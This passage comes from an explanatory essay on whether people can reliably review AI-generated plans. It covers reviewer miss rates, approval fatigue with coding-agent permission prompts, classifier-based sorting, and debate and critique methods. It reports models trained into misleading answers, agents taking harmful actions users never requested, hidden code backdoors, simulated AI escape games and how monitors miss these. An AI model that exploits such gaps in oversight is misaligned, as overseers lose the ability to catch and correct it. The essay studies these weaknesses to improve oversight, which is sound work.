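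Adjustment can change a result, but it would be odd for it to reverse all the results. One possible explanation is that the second analysis predicted mistakes and somebody labelled them as correct answers. If so, the assumptions prompt cut mistakes from 52% to 33%, a large improvement. If the labels are right, it cut correct answers by that amount, and designers should avoid it. The paper bases its recommendation of the prompt on the direct count, but a designer would want someone to recheck the data before using it.

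The result for the group without a prompt is more useful because it hardly depends on which reading is right: those people were correct 52% of the time on one reading and 48% on the other. They had to identify the planted error, which is harder than answering yes or no, but they also knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus.

People were poor judges of which prompts helped them. Participants who got both prompts rated them more helpful than participants who got only one rated theirs, but they weren't significantly more accurate than participants who got none. A company that chose its approval screen by asking users what they liked could easily choose one that doesn't improve their accuracy.

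Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people work and asked them to think aloud. Only four began with the plan. Five went more or less straight to the draft, and the other three used the plan as a reference. The prompts did send people back to the original documents and to steps they had skipped. This helps somewhat, because people can't object to a step they never read, but they may still miss the fault when they read it.

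### Asking for changes

A user who dislikes a plan can usually tell the AI to revise it. She may then trust the new version more because she had a part in it, even if it is no better.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, looked for this effect with 30 people and a simple puzzle in which a robot with two grippers has to move balls to the right rooms. Each plan listed the robot's movements in order. Plans from a conventional planning program were always correct, while those from a language model were correct half the time. In one version of the test, people could pick a line and have the language model rewrite its plan from there.

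Without revision, people correctly accepted or rejected 76% of the language model's plans. With revision, they got only 69% right but trusted the planner more, rating their trust at an average of 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 without it. The study had few participants and neither difference was statistically significant, so the results only hint that reviewers may become less critical each time they send a plan back.

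In another version, people saw an explanation of whether the plan was correct and, if not, what had gone wrong. They judged 88% of the plans correctly, a significant improvement. The researchers had prepared these explanations by hand, and each one gave away the answer, so it is surprising that people still misjudged 12% of the plans. The result is weak evidence of how well people would do with an AI's explanations of its own plan, since those might be wrong too.

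Plans for this puzzle are about as easy to check as plans can be. A checker only has to follow each ball from room to room, without predicting how people will react or what will happen in ten years. People still misjudged about a quarter of the language model's plans when they had neither an explanation nor a chance to revise. They could have done better by working through every line, and presumably some of them didn't bother.

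### Judging a plan before anyone tries it

In most experiments, researchers know which plans are faulty because they planted the faults. Another approach is to ask experts to judge plans, have someone carry the plans out, and see whether the experts change their minds.

Research ideas suit this approach because a detailed one is a plan for an experiment. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked experts to rate written proposals without knowing which came from a language model and which from researchers. The experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel.

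In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested how well those judgements held up. They recruited 43 other researchers and randomly gave each one an idea from either the AI or a person. Each recruit spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts then rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

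Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The first experts knew the field and had read the proposals carefully, but they had still overrated the AI's ideas in particular.

Selection may explain some of this. The language model produced thousands of candidate ideas on each topic, and an automatic ranking picked out the best, while each human expert wrote just one. Forty-three projects is also a small number, although completing them took several thousand hours of skilled work.

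The experiment shows that experts can miss weaknesses in a plan until someone carries it out. It doesn't measure how often they would approve something dangerous, because a disappointing research idea does no harm beyond wasting someone's time.

### Answers trained to convince

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human ratings produces answers that only seem right. They trained language models to get better ratings for answering questions about long passages and for writing short programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct.

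The training made the models' mistakes more convincing without making the models better at the tasks. People missed 65% of the wrong answers to questions about passages, up from 41% before the training, and 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. We would expect this result from the earlier argument about scores that depend on the reader.

The result is now in some doubt. *Is the evidence in “Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF” valid?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reported serious bugs in the experiments' code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. It also reported that one of the experiments, rerun with the bugs fixed, no longer gave evidence for the original claim. If the post is right, the original experiment shows that a badly built training process can make wrong answers more convincing, but not that an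 ordinary one does.

Persuasion research gives firmer evidence that training can make a model more convincing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about political questions. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate.

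So someone who judges a case by how convincing it sounds will sometimes be moved towards it by false claims. That could matter for a plan that comes with arguments in its own favour. Still, these models moved people only some way along a scale of agreement, usually on questions where reasonable people differ. Armstrong's plan would have a much stronger effect, because it is so attractive that readers feel compelled to accept it. A reviewer can also refuse to read the arguments that come with a plan.

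### Mistakes and concealed harm

Most of the faults in these studies were mistakes. The currency plan, for example, was not picked from a million others for having an error that readers would overlook. People may therefore miss more faults than they did in these studies when a system selects plans for getting approval.

For some power-seeking steps, the results may instead be too pessimistic. The bakery owner could notice that the plan gave her assistant access to her bank account without comparing nine reporting standards. Checking only for requests for money, access or authority is a narrower job than judging whether a plan is good, and the junior researchers with their list did better than the usual reviewers at a narrow job. A list would help less with the hospital scheduling system, where the hard part is deciding whether the request is reasonable.

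The people who judged the AI's plans for everyday tasks, writing and puzzles were mostly members of the public doing paid online work, and their mistakes harmed no one. An engineer who signs off a plan for a chemical plant knows far more and has much more to lose, so she would surely read more carefully than someone earning an extra five pence. But knowledge alone did not stop the peer reviewers and developers from missing around 70% of the faults, and none of these studies tested experts who would suffer for their own mistakes.

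At least half of the plans in the everyday tasks and the writing tasks were faulty. People tend to miss more faults when faults are rare, so in this respect the experiments were easier than checking plans at work. The reviewers also had no AI help, which could have led them to miss noticeably more or fewer faults.

A more direct test would give experts many plans from their own field, hide ordinary-looking harmful steps in a few of them, and let the experts take as long as they would at work. A few hundred reviews would be enough to tell a miss rate of 20% from one of 70%. But the earlier example, in which one approval could cause irreversible harm, required a miss rate of roughly 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 unsafe plans, even if the reviewers caught every one. At an hour per plan, reading just the unsafe ones would take one person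 about a year and a half of full-time work.

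## Can people keep up with the volume?

If a company's AI systems write 10,000 plans a day and each one takes ten minutes to read, reading them all takes about 1,667 hours a day. The company would need about 208 reviewers reading for eight hours without a break, or about 290 if the reviewers work five days a week and the AI systems run all seven. At $50 an hour, the reading would cost about $30 million a year.

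Many large companies could pay that. But the cost rises with every plan, and an AI can write far more than 10,000 a day. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company tracks the oversight of its own agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. If each agent wrote one plan an hour, day and night, Anthropic would need 15,000 reviewers.

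Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made that month. Most were presumably much smaller than a plan, but reviewing each one for ten seconds would have taken about 16,500 people working full time.

A company with too few reviewers can have them read every plan quickly or only some plans properly. With 50 reviewers instead of 208, either each plan gets 2.4 minutes or about a quarter of the plans get the full ten minutes.

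### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that faced this choice. (This is a different He from the one who tested plans for everyday tasks.) In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before the changes take effect. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

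The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests that got | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
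| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A good change may need no comment, so these approvals don't prove carelessness. But it would be surprising if the number of changes worth commenting on had stayed the same for each reviewer as the workload grew.

People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so the company was getting more careful human review in total. But it was also letting through about nine times as many pull requests that no human had reviewed.

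He and colleagues cite two findings as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. They warn that developers may have used AI for the safer changes, and that both measures miss many defects, failures once the code is in use, and code that becomes hard to maintain.

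The AI's code and the automated reviews may have been good enough to make up for the missing human reviews, or the human reviews may never have caught much. Either would be fine for a company whose faults show up within weeks and can be undone, but these measures would not have detected a harm like that of the refrigerator gases, which went unnoticed for more than forty years.

### Why people miss rare faults

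Volume also affects how well people read. A reviewer with less time per plan will miss more unsafe ones, and even with plenty of time she may miss more because nearly all the plans she reads are safe.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures a bit like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

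People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to need more evidence before they report something. Needing more evidence can be reasonable. Suppose an odd-looking step appears in 40% of unsafe plans and 5% of safe ones. A plan with that step is 89% likely to be unsafe if half of all plans are unsafe, but only 7.5% likely if 1% are. In the second case, a reviewer who rejects only plans that are probably unsafe will approve it, and she will usually be right. But if an unsafe plan does 100 times as much harm as a needless rejection, she should reject the plan in both cases.

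*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the effect nearly disappeared when people could take back their last answer, which suggests that many misses were slips by people used to pressing the same key. *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) used pictures more like real luggage and found that people kept missing rare items even when they could correct themselves.

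Professionals miss rare items too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 X-rays from patients with cancer to the regular workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same X-rays in a set where half of the cases had cancer.

Tiredness may matter less than people expect, at least for trained readers. In British breast screening, two people read each batch of X-rays, often in the same order, so both may be tired by the time they reach the last ones. In a trial with about 1.2 million women (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2016), the second reader went through the batch in the opposite order. This did not increase the number of cancers found.

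Airport tests show how often screening can miss rare threats outside the laboratory. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US government testers got mock weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Press reports of another round in 2017 put the failure rate at around 80%. These tests covered whole checkpoints, including body searches and machines, so they don't show how many failures were due to rarity. The testers were also trying to get through, so the tests are more like checking plans from a hostile AI than looking for honest mistakes.

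These percentages can't be applied directly to plans, because people search a picture for only a few seconds, looking for something they would recognise at once, whereas a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a plan and reason about what each step is for. But the reviewer could also start approving plans out of habit.

### Test items and second readers

Rarity is part of the problem, so a company can make faults more common by slipping fake ones into the work. Many airport X-ray machines add pictures of weapons to the images of real bags and then tell the screener whether he caught them.

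In another paper from 2007, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the misses, and most failed. Short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, with feedback after every answer, did help. People then stayed more willing to report a target when targets became rare again, but that also means more false alarms.

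Adding 100 fake unsafe plans to a day's 10,000 would take about 17 more hours of reading, or two more reviewers. The company could then measure how often its reviewers miss the fakes. It can't measure this on the real plans because nobody knows which of them are unsafe. But the measure covers only the kinds of harm that the people who wrote the fakes thought of. If all the fakes involve requests for money or access, reviewers will get good at noticing those requests but may get no better at noticing a missing precaution.

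Having two people read each plan doubles the number of reviewers needed, from 208 to 416. If their errors are independent and either can reject a plan, two reviewers who each miss 30% of unsafe plans will together miss only 9%. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of safe plans, together they will wrongly reject 19%.

A second reviewer probably helps less than they would if reviewers made independent mistakes, because reviewers tend to miss the same faults. In *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled studies of breast X-rays read by two people, with some way of settling disagreements. The second reader increased the number of cancers found by between 2% and 15%, and slightly reduced the number of women called back for more tests. If two readers each missed 30% of cancers independently, together they would find 30% more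 than one reader alone. Some of the shortfall may also come from cancers that one reader spotted but the final decision dismissed.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

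Neither figure shows that users are careless. If 97% of requests are fine, someone who reads each one closely will approve 97% of them, and so might someone who approves requests without reading them. A company can tell these users apart only if it knows which requests were bad.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 participants through a research firm for a coding study. They knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused. The automated check that now replaces these prompts in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

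By the earlier calculation, people who miss 86% of dangerous commands and approve 97% of ordinary ones reduce the odds that an approved command is dangerous by a factor of only about 1.1. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different groups of people.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. We would expect this drop from either boredom or the rarity effect, because people who see 50 harmless prompts in a row learn to expect harmless prompts. Some of the drop could also come from differences between the testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

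Anthropic ran this study and used it to justify a change to its product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command would not have harmed them. Developers whose own files were at risk would probably have done better, though it is hard to believe that 13.6% would have risen close to 89%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because different people choose different modes for different work and an AI model graded the harm.

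Users reject 39% of the plans that the same agent asks them to approve, compared with 3% of the single actions. Many of them probably reject a plan because they wanted something else, not because it is dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people catch unsafe plans. It does suggest that users read the plans. Plans come up less often than prompts to approve single actions, and they describe what users are about to get, so users have a reason to read them.

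Ignoring prompts can also be sensible. Suppose a developer gets 200 prompts a day and would need ten seconds to read each one properly. Reading them all would take her 33 minutes. If one command in 10,000 does damage that takes four hours to repair, and she approves everything, she will spend an average of about five minutes a day on repairs. Reading the prompts would take more time than it saved, even if she caught every bad command. But approving everything would be reckless if one of those commands could delete her company's customer records.

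A reviewer's trust is justified if she knows roughly how often commands go wrong and how bad the damage can get. If she approves commands because the last 50 were fine and no longer considers whether the next one might be harmful, she is being inattentive. Justified trust and inattention can look the same to an observer and even feel the same to her.

Experienced users seem to supervise AI agents differently from new users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic research reposted by The Greek Courier, found that they increasingly let the coding agent run without approving each action, but also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned which work needs watching, or they may interrupt more because they no longer approve each action beforehand.

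Interrupting an agent works only if the user is watching and can still prevent the damage. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long in case something goes wrong.

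By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had also written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. Such a rule is similar to the bakery assistant's standing access to the bank account. It saves time every day, but it can approve thousands of actions that the user hasn't seen.

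### Reading a sample

A company that can't read every plan can read a random sample. Suppose its reviewers read 300 of the day's 10,000 plans, which takes 50 hours, and find nothing unsafe. If a share p of all plans is unsafe and reviewers miss a share m of the unsafe ones, the chance of finding nothing in n plans is

(1 − p(1 − m))^n.

The 95% upper bound is the share of unsafe plans, p, at which the chance of drawing a clean sample is 5%. If the share were larger, a clean sample would be even less likely.

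| Reviewers' miss rate | Upper bound on the unsafe share | Unsafe plans this allows among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 200 |
| 86% | about 7% | about 700 |

The last row uses the miss rate from Anthropic's test. When reviewers that inattentive find no unsafe plans in a sample, there could still be hundreds a day. The true number may well be zero, but the sample isn't enough to confirm it.

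Sampling is much better at finding faults that recur. If 1 plan in 1,000 has the same fault, readers who never miss it and check 300 plans a day have a 95% chance of seeing it within ten days. The company can then search all its plans for the fault and correct the system that produces it. By that time about 100 faulty plans will have gone through, but a travel company could put those right with refunds.

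Sampling is a poor way to find a single unsafe plan. A 5% sample has a one in twenty chance of including that plan, and if the reader misses half of the unsafe plans she reads, the chance of catching it falls to one in forty. Even perfect readers would have to read 95% of the plans to have a 95% chance of catching it, which saves almost no work. Sampling can also miss harm that several plans cause together, since the plans from the six hospitals that all cut their blood stocks would rarely appear in the same sample.

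### Sorting by risk

Most plans are routine and easy to undo, so a company could instead have people read only those that are irreversible or unusual.

Simple rules can help people choose which plans to check. The bakery owner could decide to read any plan that would spend more than $500 or give anyone access to an account. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent do all his coding without approval prompts, but when it reviews other people's code for him, he checks each review before it goes out. His rule depends only on who will be affected, so he doesn't need to guess how risky each review is.

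Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in three steps. Anthropic lets the agent read files freely because reading changes nothing. The agent can also edit files within the current project, since the developer can review and undo those edits. Everything else goes to an AI classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and then reasons more carefully about anything that looked suspicious.

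The quick judgement wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 actions sampled from Anthropic's employees. It missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the careful second look cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because that last figure comes from only 52 actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

These rates are for computer commands, and the classifier usually tells the agent to look for a safer route rather than calling a human. But they suggest roughly how sorting could help the company with 10,000 plans a day. For an estimate, we can assume that 10 of the plans are unsafe and that readers miss them at the rates found in the experiment with pictures of tools.

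| Sorting | Plans that people read | Reviewers needed | Unsafe share of those plans | Readers' miss rate | Unsafe plans missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 208 | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |
| Quick judgement only | 858 | 18 | 1.1% | 30% | 35% |
| Quick judgement and second look | 48 | 1 | 17% | 16% | 30% |

On these assumptions, one person reading 48 plans catches as many unsafe ones as 208 people reading everything. The classifier misses some unsafe plans, but the rest are common enough among the plans it passes on for the reader to stay alert. The real figures would differ, and the assumed miss rate for unsorted plans may be too low, because unsafe plans are ten times rarer among them than the rarest pictures were in the experiment. Still, sorting can help people read more accurately as well as save them time.

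Whatever does the sorting then becomes the main safeguard. Anthropic's own agents are an extreme case. According to Mint, a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of their work each week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a human. At ten minutes each, one person could review those 50 in about a day. For all the other records, safety depends on software correctly judging that no human review is needed.

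The sorter has to recognise what is irreversible, which is often the hardest part of judging a plan. Access to a bank account looks easy to undo because the owner can cancel it tomorrow, but she can't get back money that has already gone abroad. Looking for unusual plans has a different weakness, because if the bakery assistant asks for slightly wider permissions every week, those requests soon become normal.

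In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when someone asked the agent to clean up a piece of work, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the work's history. A sorter would face the same difficulty with the hospital's scheduling system.

The sorter must also not rely on the plan's own claims about its safety. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It found that the classifier was worse at catching actions that went too far when its input included both the explanations and the results of the agent's actions. Hiding explanations is harder with plans than with commands, because a plan consists largely of explanation.

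Human readers can't catch an unsafe plan that the sorter never shows them, so if the sorter misses 17% of unsafe plans, the whole process misses at least 17%. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of changes to critical systems. For plans that could do irreversible harm, the sorter would need a miss rate of about 0.1%, and 52 examples are too few to establish that.

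## Can AI assistants make human reviewers reliable?

Software can filter which plans reach a reviewer and also help her read them. Researchers call the second use scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. The best known are critique, debate and decomposition.

Suppose a pharmacy chain asks an AI how to spend less on storing vaccines, and the AI proposes four steps:

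1. Move the vaccines from all 12 shops into one cold store.
2. Replace the night guard's hourly check of the fridges with sensors that send an alarm when a fridge gets warm.
3. Switch off the lights, the computers and the office network from ten at night until six in the morning.
4. Let the AI order new stock from suppliers without asking anyone.

The sensors send their alarms through the office network, which step 3 switches off. If a fridge fails at midnight, nobody hears about it, and if it starts working again before six, patients may get vaccines that no longer protect them. Steps 2 and 3 each look like a sensible saving, and they do harm only together. The chain's chief pharmacist has to approve or reject the plan.

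In critique, a second model lists possible flaws and the pharmacist checks them. The list might include the claims that one power cut could now spoil the whole stock, that the alarms won't work at night, and that the law requires a guard wherever a company stores vaccines. The first claim is true, but she may decide to accept the risk. She can confirm the second in two minutes from the sensor manual. The model invented the third, and she will have to make a phone call to find that out, or will reject a good plan if she believes it. The list also leaves out step 4, which she may now be less likely to question.

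In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one model argues for approving the plan and another argues for rejecting it. The objector says the alarms will fail at night, and the defender replies that the sensors have their own mobile connection. The objector answers that only the expensive version has one, and that the budget covers only the cheaper version. The pharmacist reviewing the plan now only has to look up a price. Proponents hope that defending a false claim takes more false claims, until one is simple enough for her to check.

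Decomposition splits the question of whether the plan is safe into smaller questions, such as whether somebody would find out within an hour that a fridge had failed. That depends on how the sensors send an alarm and whether that method works at all hours. Different people or models can answer these questions without reading the whole plan. But the result depends on how the question is split. If each question had covered only a single step, every answer could have been reassuring even if the plan was unsafe.

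### Critiques and other written help

Early tests of AI-written critiques were encouraging. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 OpenAI tried the same with code, using a model called CriticGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

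More recent evidence comes from American courts, which each year review millions of default judgments, or rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks a case against a fixed list of legal requirements and cites the documents behind each recommendation. For requirements that involve a lot of searching, it cut users' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%. If an assistant achieved that maximum reduction in errors for a reviewer who misses 20% of unsafe plans, her miss rate would fall to 7.6%.

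The courts know what they are looking for and have the evidence on file. The pharmacist can likewise look up what she needs in the sensor manual, but she can't do this for step 4 because no document specifies how much authority an ordering system should have.

More help can also make reviewers less reliable. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested whether business users could spot flaws in an AI's data analysis. In one task, the AI should have compared a range of prices but tried only one. Five of 10 people noticed this in a preliminary study, compared with 8 of 9 when the answer set out the AI's steps clearly. When the answer also listed technical alternatives to the AI's method, only 4 of 9 noticed. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though not the ones the alternatives pointed to. The groups were tiny, so these differences could easily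 be due to chance.

A larger study gives less reason for optimism. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People answered alone, then talked to an older OpenAI model that they knew was usually right, and could then change their answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right on exactly three of the four.

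People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. If they had copied the model's first answers, they would have been right 75% of the time.

The total combines two kinds of mistake. Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly, so about 62% also got it wrong. The overall figure implies that people rejected roughly 18% of the model's correct answers on the other questions. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Mistakes would be harder to catch if the model repeated them consistently.

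Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them didn't clearly improve accuracy overall, but these participants did better when the model was wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs help.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning for each question, and the answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, which is a simple kind of decomposition. Experts thought that whenever the answer was wrong, at least one question on the list would probably lead people in the right direction.

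People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. At 20 minutes a question, they did about 1,700 hours of research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. They also became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The models were from 2023. A better model would make fewer obvious mistakes, so it isn't clear that people would be better at catching the remaining ones.

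### Debate with human judges

Early experiments on debate often gave the debaters an advantage over the judge. In studies by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), only the debaters could read the text that the questions were about. Debate helped judges more than a single adviser did. Khan and colleagues also found that a stronger adviser made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time.

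*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Its 507 participants judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Other people talked to a single adviser that defended an assigned statement, which was false half the time.

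| What people got | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| A debate | 41% | 58% |
| A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The researchers deliberately included about equal numbers of people with mistaken and correct beliefs about a topic, so some groups could be expected to start below 50%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 58% is not far above guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to rule out a true figure of 50% after the debate.

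Highly confident people were right more often. In a larger pool of people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A company could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. But only 28% of people were that confident, and a quarter of them were wrong. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, so the gain in the last row of the table came from combining independent answers.

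*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate with AI judges and, as Carro and colleagues summarise the result, found that it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters should often have this advantage on the plans people most need help reviewing. The result also means that the judge can't make up for a debater who misses a flaw.

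### Arguments that nobody can fault

The case for debate assumes that when an argument is false, the other side can find a false claim in it. In 2020 Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, and Christiano described long arguments that break this assumption because they contain an error that neither debater can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose one debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. He divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The objector can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But she can't tell which one without finding a factor, and nobody can do that in practice for a number that large.

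If only one of the ten ranges contains a factor and the objector picks a range at random, she has a one in ten chance of picking the right one. Her opponent then divides that range into ten more. After three rounds, her chance of having picked the range with the factor every time is 1 in 1,000. The judge sees an objector who insists there is a mistake but never finds it, which is also what the judge would see if the argument were honest and the objector unreasonable.

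An argument for a plan could have this form too. Suppose the defender of the vaccine plan lists a thousand ways the cold store could fail and claims that the plan deals with each. The objector may have good reason to doubt that it deals with them all, perhaps because similar stores have lost stock, but be unable to say which claim is weak.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve the problem by no longer requiring the objector to find the mistake. One model, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but the other, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then has to choose a claim whose probability is wrong and specify whether it is too high or too low.

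In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true while giving almost no chance that all ten are true. Suppose the prover can't locate the factor, so it picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 (1 − 0.9) the nine times out of ten that the claim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false, so on average it gains nothing. The prover also gets a smaller initial reward for a conclusion to which the estimator gives a low probability, so it no longer benefits from a false argument just because nobody can find the error.

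The debate continues for several rounds with rising stakes, and a person judges only the last and smallest claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if people judge these final claims correctly, the prover knows the answer to every smaller question that comes up, and the argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, and a small ρ means the argument is stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the argument concludes that a majority do. That conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4.

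Arguments for safety often do badly on this measure. If a plan is safe only when ten claims are all true, one false claim overturns the conclusion. When exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be it, each claim has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 10. If any one of three alarms is enough to save the vaccines, the vaccines are lost only when all three fail, so ρ is 1. The method therefore suits plans with backups, which reviewers have good reason to prefer anyway, much better than plans in which everything has to go right.

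Without stability, the method becomes less useful but no less safe, because an unstable argument loses even if it is true. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so that number has to stay small. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, which is less reassuring when one wrong approval could do irreversible harm. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrects the error. The proof concerns ideal debaters, so it doesn't show how well people would judge the final claims in practice.

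### As the gap in ability grows

All of these methods should get harder to use as the planner becomes more capable than whoever checks it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much harder, using games in which one AI model oversees another. They described the capability gap with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games in 11.

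| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The estimates already include help from a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of three checks that each succeed 80% of the time would succeed 51% of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues chose the number of checks that gave the best result. Success fell further as the gap grew.

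Some details are more encouraging. More capable judges evaluated debates better, while more capable debaters weren't better at fooling them. More capable models wrote more working backdoors, but these weren't harder to spot. So whether oversight works seems to depend on the task as well as on how much more capable the model is than its overseer.

No people took part in the games, which are much simpler than real oversight. The researchers measured general ability by people's votes on which chatbot had answered better, and those votes partly reflect charm. I trust the direction of these results more than the percentages.

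### Checkers that read the plan first

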